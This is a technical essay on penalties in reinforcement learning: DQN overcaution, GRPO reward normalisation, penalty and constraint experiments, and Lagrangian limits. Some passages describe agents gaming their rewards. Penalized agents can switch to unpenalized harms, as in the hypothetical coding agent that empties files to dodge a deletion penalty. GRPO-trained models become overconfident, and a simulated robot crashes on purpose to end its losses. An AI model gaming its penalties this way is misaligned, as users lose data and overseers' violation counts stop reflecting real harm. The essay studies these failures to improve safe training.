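Networks can also learn too much from early penalties. In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) trained DQNs on a grid representing an island. The agent received a reward for reaching a goal and a penalty for stepping into the water, which ended the attempt. The four maps had different goals and coastlines, so the agent could not simply memorise a route.

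After early penalties, the DQN gave low values to actions everywhere on the island, even far from the water. It then moved back and forth between two or three squares near the start until time ran out, so it stayed out of the water but rarely reached the goal. This amounts to the hot stove effect spreading from dangerous squares to safe ones, because the network generalised from a few bad experiences and the agent then stopped exploring.

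When Mani and colleagues gave the agent its distance from the nearest water, it learned to distinguish dangerous squares from safe ones and found a good route. The penalty was the same with and without this information, so its size alone did not cause the excessive caution. The agent also needed information about where the penalty applied.

In most tasks, no one can supply such a distance in advance. Mani and colleagues therefore trained a network to predict how many steps separate a situation from the nearest failure, using experience from both earlier policies and the current one. They added this prediction to the agent's observations and, unlike Lipton and colleagues, did not use it to change the reward.

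They tested the method on four simulated tasks, with four existing algorithms that limit harm during training. In all 16 combinations, average performance rose and the average number of failures or amount of harm fell, although some differences were small compared with the variation between runs. In a task where a robot hand turns a pen, for example, one algorithm dropped the pen 4,797 times during training instead of 6,667, and its final score rose from 4,154 to 7,176. In a driving task, the same algorithm's success rate rose from 9% to 47%, while the total harm from its collisions fell by about a quarter.

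A designer can also introduce a penalty gradually. Lipton and colleagues increased λ from zero during training because large values were more stable that way. This gives the agent time to explore before the full penalty applies but permits more accidents at the start, so it suits a simulator better than a real road.

The predicted number of steps to a failure can also be misleading. Mani and colleagues give the example of a long single-lane track that ends in an unsafe place. At the entrance, the failure is still many steps away, so entering looks safe even though it commits the agent to reaching the unsafe place.

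## Agents trained by policy gradients

A Q-learner estimates how much each action is worth. Policy-gradient methods instead change the probabilities of the actions directly, making an action more likely after a high reward and less likely after a low one. Developers often train language models this way. The average policy-gradient update does not show the small-sample effect, but a single training run can still settle on High-Risk before its first accident, and one popular way of rescaling rewards restores the full effect.

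### The average update

In the simplest version, the agent has a number θ for each option, called its preference. The softmax rule turns preferences into probabilities:

π(a) = e^θ(a) / (sum of e^θ over all options).

In each round, the agent picks an option at random according to these probabilities and receives a reward R. It then adds η(1 − π)R to the preference of the chosen option and subtracts ηπR from the preference of each other option, where η is the step size and π is the current probability of the option being updated. If R is negative, the chosen option's preference falls and the others rise.

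Averaged over the agent's random choice and the random outcome, the preference for option a changes by

η × π(a) × [r(a) − r̄],

where r(a) is the option's expected value and r̄ is the average of the expected values, weighted by the current probabilities. An option gains if it is better on average than what the agent does now.

This holds no matter how few outcomes each update uses. Each update changes the preferences in proportion to the reward, so a loss of 20 moves them more than 13 times as far as a payoff of 1.5, which makes up for the loss being rare. A naive sampler, by contrast, chooses High-Risk whenever it leads in the sample, regardless of the size of the lead.

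Suppose that Safe pays 1.35 and the agent starts with equal probabilities. The expected updates per unit of step size are then:

| Option | Tax 0.4 | Tax 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safe | +.171 | +.214 |
| Low-Risk | +.038 | −.048 |
| High-Risk | −.209 | −.166 |

The probability of choosing High-Risk falls during training at both taxes. It falls more slowly at the higher one because the tax has lowered the average that High-Risk is compared with from 0.837 to 0.708, while its own expected value is still 0.21.

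Despite this slower decline, when the probabilities are equal, the accident rate starts to fall at exactly the same speed under both taxes. Under the heavy tax, the faster loss of Low-Risk makes up for the slower loss of High-Risk. After that, the accident rate is lower under the heavy tax. If the agent followed the expected update in very small steps, its accident rate would end up about 29% lower at a tax of 0.8 than at 0.4.

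### Runs that commit too early

An agent learns from sampled rounds, and early in training these often include no accident. When the agent chooses each action with equal probability, 54% of runs have no accident in the first 20 rounds. At a tax of 0.4, the average update over accident-free rounds is +.039 for Low-Risk and +.006 for High-Risk. At a tax of 0.8, it is −.05 for Low-Risk and +.05 for High-Risk. Until its first accident, the agent therefore drifts towards Low-Risk under the 0.4 tax and towards High-Risk under the 0.8 tax.

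The effect of this early drift depends on the step size. With η = 0.01, 20 accident-free rounds add about 0.01 to the preference for High-Risk, and a single accident subtracts 0.13. The agent is still close to its starting policy when the first accident corrects the drift.

With η = 1, five accident-free choices of High-Risk raise its probability from 33% to 92%. About 11% of runs begin this way. An accident on the next try would lower the probability to 50%. But the factor 1 − π shrinks the update when the agent chooses an option it was nearly certain to choose, so once High-Risk has a probability of 99%, an accident lowers it only to 98.7%.

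With a step size of η = 10, one accident-free try of High-Risk reduces the combined probability of the other two options to less than one in a million. This happens on the first try in 31% of runs, whatever the tax. A step size this large is unrealistic, but it shows how an agent can become almost certain to choose an option after trying it once.

*Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) introduced a measure of this tendency called the committal rate. It measures how fast the combined probability of all other actions shrinks if an agent happens to choose the same action in every round. A rate of 1 means that this probability shrinks like 1/t, where t is the number of rounds. The rate is infinite if the probability shrinks exponentially.

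An agent is certain to find the best action eventually only if every inferior action has a committal rate of at most 1. At such a rate, the chances of trying another action add up to infinity over time, so the agent eventually tries one. If these chances shrink exponentially, their sum is finite, and the agent may never try another action again.

The softmax update above has a rate of exactly 1. Mei and colleagues proved that two other methods have an infinite rate and can settle permanently on any action, including the worst. One, the natural policy gradient, divides the reward by the probability of the chosen action, and the other rescales every update to the same length. Both are much faster than the softmax update when the agent knows the exact gradient, but they can fail when it has to estimate the gradient from its own choices. Without outside information about which action is best,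 an algorithm can't both learn this fast and be certain to find the best action.

These proofs assume positive rewards without noise, so they don't directly cover the three-option problem, but the danger seems to carry over. Under the natural gradient with η = 1, an agent that almost always chooses High-Risk adds 1.5 to its preference for that option in 94% of rounds and subtracts 20 in the other 6%. The preference rises by 0.21 per round on average, so it can grow without limit despite the accidents.

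Many popular algorithms build on the natural gradient. Mei and colleagues suggest that this is why the same algorithm can succeed or fail depending on its random starting point, and they recommend doing several independent runs and keeping the best. When accidents are rare, comparing the runs requires a large sample. A ten-round test of High-Risk would more often than not include no accidents, and at a tax of 0.8 the run that had settled on High-Risk would then look best.

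### Convergence without a deadline

*Small steps no more* (2025) proves that the softmax update eventually finds the best action with probability 1 at any constant step size, as long as rewards are bounded and no two actions have the same expected value. The three-option problem meets both conditions at taxes of 0.4 and 0.8, so the agent eventually chooses Safe nearly all the time. An earlier proof required a very small step size, about 0.00007 in the example the 2025 paper simulates.

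The theorem sets no limit on how long this takes. The paper gives a rate of improvement, but it applies only after the best action has become the most likely one, which can take arbitrarily long. In the simulations, agents chose among four actions with average rewards of 0.2, 0.05, −0.1 and −0.4. All runs with step sizes of 1 and 10 converged quickly. With a step size of 100, one run in ten was still far from the best action after a million rounds, as were three in ten with a step size of 1,000.

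The rewards in these simulations varied only slightly around their averages, with no rare, large losses. In the three-option problem with η = 10, an agent that had committed to High-Risk on its first try would take about 1.6 million rounds on average to try anything else. It would have nearly 100,000 accidents in that time, which is consistent with the theorem.

### Group-relative training

Policy-gradient methods usually subtract a baseline, such as the policy's recent average reward, from the reward. The difference is called the advantage. Actions with a positive advantage become more likely, and a good baseline makes the updates less noisy. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm, trains a second network to predict the baseline. For a language model, that network can be as large as the model.

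*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model makes several attempts, or rollouts, at the same task, and the average reward of this group serves as the baseline. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of their spread:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

DeepSeekMath used groups of 64 answers to each mathematics question. Groups of four or eight are common because every rollout costs computing time.

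The division has a large effect in the three-option problem. Take a group with four Low-Risk and four High-Risk rollouts at a tax of 0.8, with accidents independent across rollouts. If nothing goes wrong, the rewards are 1.2 and 1.5, the average is 1.35 and the standard deviation is 0.15. Each High-Risk rollout then has an advantage of +1 and each Low-Risk rollout −1, so the High-Risk advantages add up to +4. The next table gives this sum for the other cases too:

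| Accidents in the group | Probability | High-Risk sum, undivided | Standard deviation | High-Risk sum, divided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | .69 | +0.60 | 0.15 | +4.00 |
| One, on High-Risk | .18 | −10.15 | 7.06 | −1.44 |
| One, on Low-Risk | .09 | +11.20 | 7.07 | +1.58 |
| Two or more | .05 | varies | varies | varies |
| Average over all groups | | −0.71 | | +2.6 |

Without the division, the average is negative, which is correct because High-Risk is worth less than Low-Risk. With the division, the average is strongly positive, so training makes High-Risk more likely. These figures were calculated from the payoffs, not measured in a trained model.

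The sign changes because GRPO divides by each group's spread, and the loss of 20 from one accident makes that spread about 47 times as large as in a group with no accidents. An accident-free group therefore gets about 47 times as much weight relative to a group with one accident.

At a tax of 0.4, the accident-free rewards are 1.6 for Low-Risk and 1.5 for High-Risk. The divided sum for High-Risk averages −2.9, so training favours Low-Risk. If the policy kept moving in these directions, it would end up choosing Low-Risk under the moderate tax and High-Risk under the heavy one, so the heavier tax would double the accident rate from 3% to 6%. A tiny lead is enough to change the direction. At a tax of 0.51, High-Risk's accident-free reward is only 0.01 points higher than Low-Risk's, but its advantages in an accident-free group still add up to +4.

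Adding Safe to the group doesn't help much. With three rollouts of each option at a tax of 0.8, Safe's reward in an accident-free group equals the group average, so its advantage is zero. Over all groups, the divided advantages sum to about +2.5 on average for High-Risk and only +0.3 for Safe. Without the division, the sums would average −1.5 for High-Risk and +1.9 for Safe.

The effect depends on two frequent payoffs that differ slightly and a rare, much larger loss. If the reward only recorded whether an accident had happened, all rewards in an accident-free group would be equal and cause no update, and the remaining groups would on average push the policy away from High-Risk. This fits Davis and Recht's proof, cited in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026), that GRPO maximizes an arcsine transformation of the expected reward. For right-or-wrong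 rewards, that transformation rises with the probability of success, so it can't change which policy is best.

The example is also unusually simple because each option always gives the same reward when no accident occurs. Rewards could also vary for unrelated reasons, such as how well the agent did the rest of the task. If this variation has a standard deviation of 1 point, the rewards in an accident-free group no longer have a tiny spread, and the average sum for High-Risk drops from +2.6 to about +0.3. At a standard deviation of around 3 points, the reversal disappears. The danger is therefore greatest when the model does the ordinary part of the task so reliably that its rewards barely differ.

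### Evidence from predicting chance events

The closest experimental evidence comes from models that learn to state probabilities. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to predict whether an event would happen and rewarded them with the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome. A model maximizes its expected reward by stating the true probability.

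The division can reverse this incentive. Suppose that the event happens 70% of the time, and that a group has two rollouts, one with a forecast of 70% and the other with a forecast of 90%. The 90% forecast earns 0.25 more than the 70% forecast if the event happens and 1.10 less if it doesn't, so the honest forecast of 70% earns more on average. But after the division, the rollout with the higher reward gets an advantage of +1 and the other gets −1, however large the difference was. This favors the overconfident forecast, because it earns the higher reward 70% of the time.

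Bereket and Leskovec first used a minimal model that chose among 99 probabilities for questions in 20 categories. With GRPO, it learned to answer 1% for every category where the true probability was below one half and 99% for the others. Its average calibration error, the gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, was 0.24. The error fell below 0.01 when they removed GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards in each group. PPO did equally well, and so did a method that compares each rollout's reward with the average reward of the others.

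They then trained Qwen3-4B, a language model with about 4 billion parameters, to predict whether disabling a gene would have a strong effect on a cell. The calibration error was 0.29 with the division and 0.04 or less without it or with the alternatives. When their probabilities were read as yes or no, all versions were right 67% or 68% of the time, so checking only accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

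The policies in these experiments made a large loss more likely in exchange for a small, frequent gain, as in the eight-rollout example. But the models were choosing what to predict, not whether to do something dangerous, and the experiments did not vary a penalty.

The bias need not lead to overconfidence. *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains forecasting agents with GRPO but omits the division, shows that the division leaves the best answer unchanged only if the spread of rewards is the same for every outcome. Otherwise, it can make predictions more or less extreme, or shift probability from one outcome to another. The division could likewise make a policy avoid an action that usually brings a small loss but occasionally a large gain, even if that action is the best on average.

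### Why larger groups help

In a large group, nearly every update includes accidents, and the standard deviation hardly changes from one group to the next. Dividing by an almost constant number rescales the updates without changing their direction. The following table continues the example at a tax of 0.8. Half of the rollouts in each group are Low-Risk and half are High-Risk.

| Group size | Chance of no accident | Average advantage per High-Risk rollout |
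| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 91% | +.88 |
| 8 | 69% | +.65 |
| 40 | 16% | +.12 |
| 80 | 2.5% | −.01 |
| Very large | 0 | −.04 |

The sign changes at a group size of about 70. At that size, fewer than 4% of groups are free of accidents, but their extra weight still cancels out all the others. The 64 rollouts that DeepSeekMath used would be slightly too few here, and rarer accidents would require even larger groups.

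Zhou and colleagues prove that GRPO is asymptotically equivalent to an ideal algorithm that knows the policy's true expected reward at every step. This equivalence holds only in the limit, so errors could still be large in a group of eight.

A larger group may not always be better. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) studies rewards that depend on what the other rollouts did, such as a bonus for giving a different answer. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. At a group size of two, this division keeps only the sign of the difference between the two rewards. At larger sizes, it adds a distortion that rises and falls as the group grows. At group sizes of four and eight, a language model with 9 billion parameters ended training within 0.01 of the paper's numerical predictions.

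Larger groups also don't help if all rollouts in a group share the same chance event. In Bereket and Leskovec's experiments, every prediction in a group concerned the same observed outcome. They calculated that the bias would still be strong with 1,000 predictions per group.

The original three-option problem can also be set up this way, because its accidents overlap. Suppose all rollouts in a group face the same round, and half of them again choose each risky option. In 94% of groups there are no accidents, and each High-Risk rollout has an advantage of +1. In 3%, only the High-Risk rollouts have accidents, and their advantage is −1. In the last 3%, every rollout loses 20 and there is no update. The average advantage of High-Risk is +.91 at every group size. In practice, this could happen if every rollout starts from the same simulated road with the same hidden hazard. A designer would then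 need to vary the starting conditions more within each group or leave out the division.

### Dropping the division

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposed removing the division for a different reason. On a question that is very easy or very hard, nearly all answers earn the same reward, so the spread is small and dividing by it gives the question extra weight. Liu and colleagues also removed a term that penalized long wrong answers less than short ones. They call the result Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right".

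Dr. GRPO's advantage is the reward minus the group average. Murphy shows that this is a constant multiple of the leave-one-out advantage, which compares each rollout's reward with the average of the others. With eight rollouts, the multiple is 7/8. The leave-one-out estimate is unbiased, so Dr. GRPO's average update points in the correct direction at every group size, as the simple softmax update does. In the eight-rollout example, the High-Risk sum averages −0.71, as it should.

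Even without the division, individual updates vary greatly. The undivided sum is +0.6 in 69% of groups, and the correction comes from a few groups with sums of about −10 or lower. The policy hardly moves between accidents if the step size is small enough, but with a large step size it can still settle on High-Risk before the first accident.

Liu and colleagues also point out that dividing by a standard deviation is common in reinforcement learning, but the standard deviation is usually computed over a whole batch of tasks. A batch of hundreds of rollouts will usually include accidents, and every group in it shares the same divisor, so accident-free groups no longer get 47 times the weight of the others.

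Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that GRPO and its variants Dr. GRPO and DAPO differ in how they treat the standard deviation of a group's rewards. GRPO divides by it, Dr. GRPO does not, and DAPO discards groups where it is zero because all rewards are equal. Discarding those groups would not prevent the reversal, because an accident-free group with both risky options has a standard deviation of 0.15.

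Removing the division seems to do little harm in other tasks. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) found that the division generally lowered final performance on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) trained a model to express its uncertainty, and its scores were 0.06 higher on average without the division. The division made little difference in the tournament paper's tests. None of these comparisons involved rare, large losses, where whether to divide should matter most.

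### Rare outcomes that small groups miss

Research on small groups has mostly asked how they treat rare successes. A language model may know several ways to solve a problem and use some of them only occasionally. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculated how often a group leads to an update without containing a particular rare solution. Let μ be the probability of a correct answer of any kind, τ the probability of the rare correct one, and N the group size. The chance is

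(1 − τ)^N − (μ − τ)^N − (1 − μ)^N.

The first term is the chance that the rare solution is missing. The other two subtract the groups in which all answers are correct or all are wrong, since these cause no update. With μ = .5 and τ = .05, the result is 45% for two rollouts, 71% for four, 66% for eight and 19% for 32. Very small groups often cause no update and large ones usually include the rare solution, so medium-sized groups are the most likely to reinforce only the common solutions.

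The rare solutions then lose probability. Plyusov and colleagues simulated a policy with 128,000 possible actions, 10,000 of them correct. The total probability of a correct action rose at every group size, but with medium-sized groups it became concentrated on a few of them. To counter this, they gave less weight to groups in which most answers were already correct.

In tests on Qwen2.5-7B with groups of eight, the new weights raised the share of mathematics problems for which at least one of 256 attempts was correct. That share rose from 64.1% to 70.3% with GRPO and from 69.3% to 72.5% with DAPO. On a set of competition problems, groups of eight with the new weights did about as well on this measure as ordinary groups of 32.

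In *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) describe how such losses reinforce themselves. A common solution appears more often in the group, gets more of the update and becomes more common still. A solution with a probability far below 1/N is usually absent from a group of N and keeps losing probability. For example, a solution with a probability of 1% appears in only about 8% of groups of eight. In a small test with three correct outputs, the policy came to favour one of them, determined by chance, even when all three started equally likely.

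*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies an error that appears when one looks only at groups that cause an update. Suppose a model solves a problem 5% of the time. Most groups of eight answers contain no correct answer and cause no update. Any group that does cause an update has at least one correct answer, so its average is at least 12.5%, more than twice the true rate. Because this average is the baseline, the baseline is too high and a correct answer gets too little credit. On easy problems, the same error makes the penalty for a wrong answer too small.

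For groups of two to eight, Yang and colleagues calculated how often the advantage is too low, assuming that all success rates within a range are equally likely:

| True success rate | Chance that the advantage is too low |
| --- | --- |
| below 50% | more than 63% |
| below 25% | more than 78% |
| below 12.5% | 100% |

The errors on easy problems mirror these. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't remove the bias.

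Easy problems are the closer parallel to rare accidents, because failure on them is rare. But this bias could not by itself make High-Risk look better than Low-Risk. The groups left out of the analysis would have added nothing to the update, so without the division the average over all groups still points in the right direction. Yang and colleagues also note that the group average is unbiased when one counts every group. Their result concerns how strongly the model learns from easy and hard problems, not how it ranks actions within one problem.

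When a group misses a rare solution, that solution becomes less likely, so later groups miss it more often. Missing a rare accident instead makes the risky action more likely, so later groups see more of its accidents. With undivided rewards, these accidents tend to correct the mistake, unless the policy already chooses the action almost every time. They may not correct it when rewards are divided. For example, in a group of seven High-Risk rollouts and one Low-Risk rollout at a tax of 0.8, there is a 37% chance of at least one accident, yet the average update still favours High-Risk.

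## What happened when penalties were raised in training

Raising a penalty in training has mostly made the violations it covers rarer or left them about as common. The penalty could still have made other behavior worse, because most such experiments count only the violations they penalize. Interpreting the results requires knowing whether a violation still increased the agent's total reward after the penalty and what else the agent could have done.

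### A collision penalty raised fifty-fold

Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, trained a simulated robot arm to move its hand to a goal past two upright pillars. The agent observed its hand and the goal but not the pillars. The pillars drifted by up to 15 mm but stood in roughly the same places every time, so the agent could learn from its rewards to go around them. The direct path to the goal always hit at least one pillar. The hand could pass through a pillar, but the agent received a penalty for every step the hand was inside it. Every step also carried a small penalty, which discouraged detours.

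Hao trained 30 policies with PPO at the standard collision penalty of 0.2 per step, then ten policies each at penalties of 5 and 10. The pillars always had a radius of 30 mm in training, but up to 55 mm in the tests. The table shows how far the hand stayed from the pillars at the training radius, and how often it reached the goal without a collision at three radii.

| Penalty per step | Average clearance | Safe successes, 30 mm | 40 mm | 55 mm |
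| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 9.6 mm | 92.5% | 32.9% | 9.5% |
| 5 | 9.9 mm | 94.8% | 24.4% | 8.8% |
| 10 | 17.3 mm | 90.2% | 55.6% | 18.0% |
| 0.2, plus a penalty for being close | 47.9 mm | 94.3% | 94.3% | 89.4% |

At the training radius, the penalty of 10 reduced the share of attempts with a collision from 6.5% to 1.0%. But with the widest pillars, most attempts failed at all three penalties. The penalty of 10 was large enough to matter, since a single step inside a pillar subtracted twice the bonus for reaching the goal. However, the penalty was zero outside the pillars, so the agent had no reason to keep a greater distance than the training pillars required. A clearance of 17 mm would roughly cover the drift. The agent had never encountered a wider pillar, and a larger penalty can't teach it to avoid accidents that don't occur in training.

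With 40 mm pillars, safe successes fell from 32.9% to 24.4% when the penalty rose from 0.2 to 5, but this drop is probably noise. The 30 standard runs varied so much that, if the other ten varied as much, the standard error of the difference would be about 12 percentage points. Hao also treats the two sets of results as indistinguishable.

The additional penalty in the last row applied when the hand was within 80 mm of a pillar and increased as the hand came closer. Like the danger predictor of Lipton and colleagues, it penalized the approach to an accident. All 30 policies trained with it succeeded safely in at least half of their attempts at the widest radius, compared with two of the ten trained with a collision penalty of 10. They also stopped colliding after a median of 15,000 training steps, instead of 127,500.

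Keeping this margin made paths about 19% longer, and at the end of training the hand reached the goal in 93.5% of attempts instead of 99.0%. When Hao doubled the weight of the proximity penalty, three of ten policies never learned to reach the goal. Someone who counted only collisions could mistake such policies for safe and useful ones.

The worst outcome came in preliminary runs where a collision ended the attempt. Without the proximity penalty, the policy ended up colliding in every training attempt. Hao did not test why, but a likely reason is that the agent lost reward at every step until the attempt ended. If it hadn't yet learned to reach the goal, crashing was the quickest way to stop the losses. Russell and Norvig's agent has the same incentive to enter the bad exit when each move carries a large penalty.

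### When a larger penalty outweighs the gain

Yun and colleagues compared penalties that were much further apart, 1 and 1,000 for each step outside the safety limits. They used soft actor-critic, an algorithm that rewards the policy for keeping its actions varied as well as for doing the task. In one task, a simulated vehicle followed a winding line that repeatedly left the lane. In the other, a simulated drone flew a vertical loop whose top was above a 3 m ceiling. The agent therefore had to give up some accuracy to stay safe. They trained ten policies per method and tested each in 1,000 episodes, counting an episode as safe only if every step was within the limits.

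| Task | Penalty | Safe episodes | Typical tracking error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vehicle | 1 | 1.8% | 0.53 m |
| Vehicle | 1,000 | 100% | 1.11 m |
| Drone | 1 | 47.3% | 1.00 m |
| Drone | 1,000 | 99.9% | 1.14 m |

By our calculation, the low penalty failed because the vehicle got a higher reward by leaving the lane. At its farthest point, the line is 0.7 m outside the lane. A vehicle that stops at the edge of the lane there loses 50 × (0.7/1.8)² ≈ 7.6 points per step for being off the line, while one that follows the line loses only the penalty of 1. More training would not have changed this. A penalty of 1,000 far exceeds the reward gained by following the line.

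Raising the penalty reduced violations in both tasks. But the results cover only two penalty values, so they don't show whether violations fell steadily between them or rose at some point. The high penalty also made the vehicle more cautious than necessary. With Yun and colleagues' safety layer, which corrects unsafe control inputs, the vehicle was equally safe and its tracking error was only 0.53 m.

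The drone results are partly due to the starting policy, which could already fly the loop. Yun and colleagues began training from it to avoid poor early exploration. An untrained agent facing a penalty of 1,000 might learn to avoid the ceiling without learning to fly the loop.

The large number of test episodes also matters, because a policy that breaks the limits once in 1,000 episodes would pass a ten-episode test 99% of the time. Yun and colleagues used ten-episode tests to choose which saved version of each policy to evaluate, but their reported rates come from 10,000 episodes per method.

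### What a count of violations can miss

None of these experiments reproduces the choice between Low-Risk and High-Risk. To detect a switch to a more dangerous action, researchers have to give the agent such an action, leave it unpenalized and record how often the agent takes it. Counting only the penalized violation would miss the switch, just as recording only the use of Low-Risk in the three-option problem would miss a switch to High-Risk.

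Yun and colleagues made the ceiling the drone's only safety limit, so a drone that avoided it by flying too low would have counted as safe. There is no evidence that this happened, and the reward for following the loop discouraged it. The vehicle's limits covered its position and heading but not its speed. The published figures allow a partial check of its speed. The typical speed error was 2.14 m/s at the low penalty and 1.85 m/s at the high one, so the vehicle does not seem to have sacrificed speed accuracy to stay in its lane.

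Hao checked whether the trained policies avoided collisions by lifting the robot's hand over the pillars, which had open space above them. None of them did. Hao also tried 75 scripted paths over the pillars for each of 12 goals and compared their rewards with those of the learned paths. A scripted path earned more than the learned one for only one to three of the goals, depending on the reward used in training. Designers can use this kind of check before they raise a penalty to measure what the agent would gain from an alternative. However, the simulator registered collisions only for the robot's hand, so it would have missed a policy that hit a pillar with the elbow.

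The same problem could arise if designers penalized a coding agent for deleting files but not for overwriting them. If a file were in its way, the agent could replace the contents with nothing. It would delete fewer files, but the user would still lose the data. To find out whether the penalty helped, the designers would have to count files whose contents were lost instead of deletion commands.

One alternative is to penalize every action that a safety check would block. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, studied this method with a small drone, in simulation and in real flight. A safety filter predicts whether the drone could remain within its limits after a proposed action. If not, the filter corrects the action, as the safety layer of Yun and colleagues does. The agent then loses

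α × (size of the correction)²,

where α sets the weight of the penalty. This gives the agent feedback before any violation occurs, and the penalty is larger for proposals that need more correction. An action escapes the penalty only if the filter considers it safe, so a more dangerous alternative is exempt only if the filter fails to recognise the danger.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues found that training with the filter improved the drone's performance when the filter was still active after training. But they warn that an agent can come to depend on its filter, and that the penalty doesn't guarantee the agent will propose only safe actions. In Yun and colleagues' experiments, removing the drone's safety layer after training reduced the share of safe episodes from 100% to zero.

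### Setting a limit instead of a penalty

A designer who wants at most one accident in 100 rounds usually doesn't know which penalty will achieve that, so they have to guess one, train a policy, measure the result and try again. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that designers should instead state the limit directly as a constraint. Training then looks for the best-performing policy that meets it.

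The Lagrangian method replaces the fixed penalty with a multiplier, λ, that changes during training. It usually starts at zero. Each cycle then has three steps:

1. Measure how much harm the current policy causes, such as its accident rate.
2. Add η × (harm − limit) to λ, where η is a step size. If the result is negative, set λ to zero.
3. Update the policy to increase its reward minus λ × harm.

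The penalty λ rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while the policy is below it. If η is zero, λ never changes and the method is the same as using a fixed penalty.

The three-option problem shows why a fixed penalty may be unable to meet a limit exactly. Suppose Safe earns 0.6 points, there is no tax, and the designer wants an accident rate of 1%. With an extra penalty of λ per accident, Low-Risk is worth 1.34 − 0.03λ, which matches Safe when λ is about 24.7. A perfectly informed agent always chooses Low-Risk below that penalty and Safe above it, so its accident rate is either 3% or zero. The best policy that meets the limit chooses Low-Risk a third of the time and Safe otherwise, earning about 0.85 points per round before the extra penalty. At the penalty where the two options are equal, this mixture is worth the same as either option alone, so the agent has no reason to prefer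 it.

Ramirez and colleagues prove a similar result for a simple problem with a curved trade-off. No fixed penalty leads to the best solution within the limit, because every penalty gives either the solution to the problem without the limit or one much more cautious than necessary. The Lagrangian method found the correct solution at every limit they tested, provided they damped the changes in the multiplier.

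They also compared the methods on a classification task in which the average predicted probability of one class had to be at least 70%. They tried the same 20 values as fixed penalties and as step sizes for the multiplier. None of the fixed penalties came within one percentage point of the target, while 15 of the step sizes did. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer search might have found a fixed penalty that worked, so the comparison makes fixed penalties look somewhat worse than they are. But it shows that the step size needed less careful tuning than a fixed penalty. Using the multiplier took about 5% more time in this task and less than 2% more in another.

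Ramirez and colleagues also argue that explicit limits make designers more accountable. Others can check whether a policy meets a 1% limit, and raising the limit to 2% visibly weakens the requirement, whereas lowering a penalty from 30 to 20 can have the same effect but look like routine tuning. They accept fixed penalties for things that designers want to discourage without setting a particular threshold.

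A limit can still increase accidents if it applies to the wrong quantity. Suppose there is no Safe option, and designers require the agent to choose Low-Risk in at most 10% of rounds instead of limiting accidents. The multiplier then penalizes Low-Risk choices. It rises to 1.13, where the two risky options are equally good, and the agent can meet the limit by choosing High-Risk 90% of the time. This raises the accident rate from 3% to 5.7%. With a limit on accidents, the multiplier would penalize High-Risk twice as heavily as Low-Risk.

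### Multipliers that react late

The multiplier changes only after the policy has broken the limit or become safer than necessary, so it can be too small at first and too large later. In the example with Safe at 0.6, suppose the agent always chooses whichever option is currently best. While it chooses Low-Risk, its accident rate is 2 percentage points above the limit, and the multiplier rises by 0.02η per cycle. Once it switches to Safe, its accident rate is 1 point below the limit, and the multiplier falls by 0.01η per cycle. The agent switches back and forth, spending about a third of the cycles on Low-Risk. The average accident rate over training is 1%, as intended, but the final policy's rate is either 3% or 0%, depending on when training stops.

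Rare accidents add noise to this process. If the agent always chooses Low-Risk and each cycle measures 20 rounds, 54% of cycles contain no accident and the multiplier falls. A cycle with one accident has a measured rate of 5%, which raises the multiplier by four times as much as an accident-free cycle lowers it. When the multiplier is away from zero, these changes are correct on average, but it can still fluctuate widely. Ramirez and colleagues list such noise among the unsolved problems of constrained training. They also note that a policy can meet its limit in training and break it on new data. Hao warns that this could happen to a robot trained under a limit on collisions and then faced with wider pillars.

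Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, try to correct for the delay. When the policy exceeds the limit, their method immediately adds

α × (harm − limit) / (squared steepness)

to the multiplier. Steepness here means how strongly a small change in the policy affects the harm, and α sets the strength of the correction. Where the harm changes slowly, the method pushes harder. Where it changes quickly, a strong push could make the policy much too cautious, so the method uses a weaker one. The extra term disappears once the policy meets the limit.

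Belouadah and colleagues tested the method on nine simulated tasks, with five runs each. Some tasks penalized robots for moving too fast and others for entering unsafe areas, and the limit was always an average cost of 25 per episode. PPO with an ordinary multiplier ended above the limit in four tasks, but only one of these violations, an average cost of 30.5, was clearly larger than the uncertainty. The new method ended below the limit in all nine. They used different values of α for the two kinds of task, so a designer would still have to tune α. They also warn that their estimate of steepness can be noisy when costs are sparse, as they usually are when accidents are rare.

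A constrained method can also do worse than a large fixed penalty. In Yun and colleagues' vehicle task, 30.0% of episodes were safe with a Lagrangian version of soft actor-critic, compared with 100% with the fixed penalty of 1,000. For the drone, the figures were 58.6% and 99.9%. Constrained policy optimization, which is designed to keep each update within the limit, produced 64.2% safe episodes for the vehicle and 70.0% for the drone.

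The limit in these experiments was zero violations, which may explain part of the difference. The measured harm can never be below zero, so the multiplier can only rise or stay the same, and its final size depends on the step size and the length of training. A fixed penalty of 1,000 is high from the start. It also doesn't need to be set precisely, because a limit of zero leaves no acceptable number of violations to aim for. Fixed penalties are harder to set when the limit lies between zero and the number of violations the agent would commit without a penalty.

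### Penalties for wrong answers

A language model answering a question can guess, which is risky, or say that it doesn't know, which is safe. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses w points. If the model is right with probability p, guessing is worth p − w(1 − p), so it should answer only if

p > w / (1 + w).

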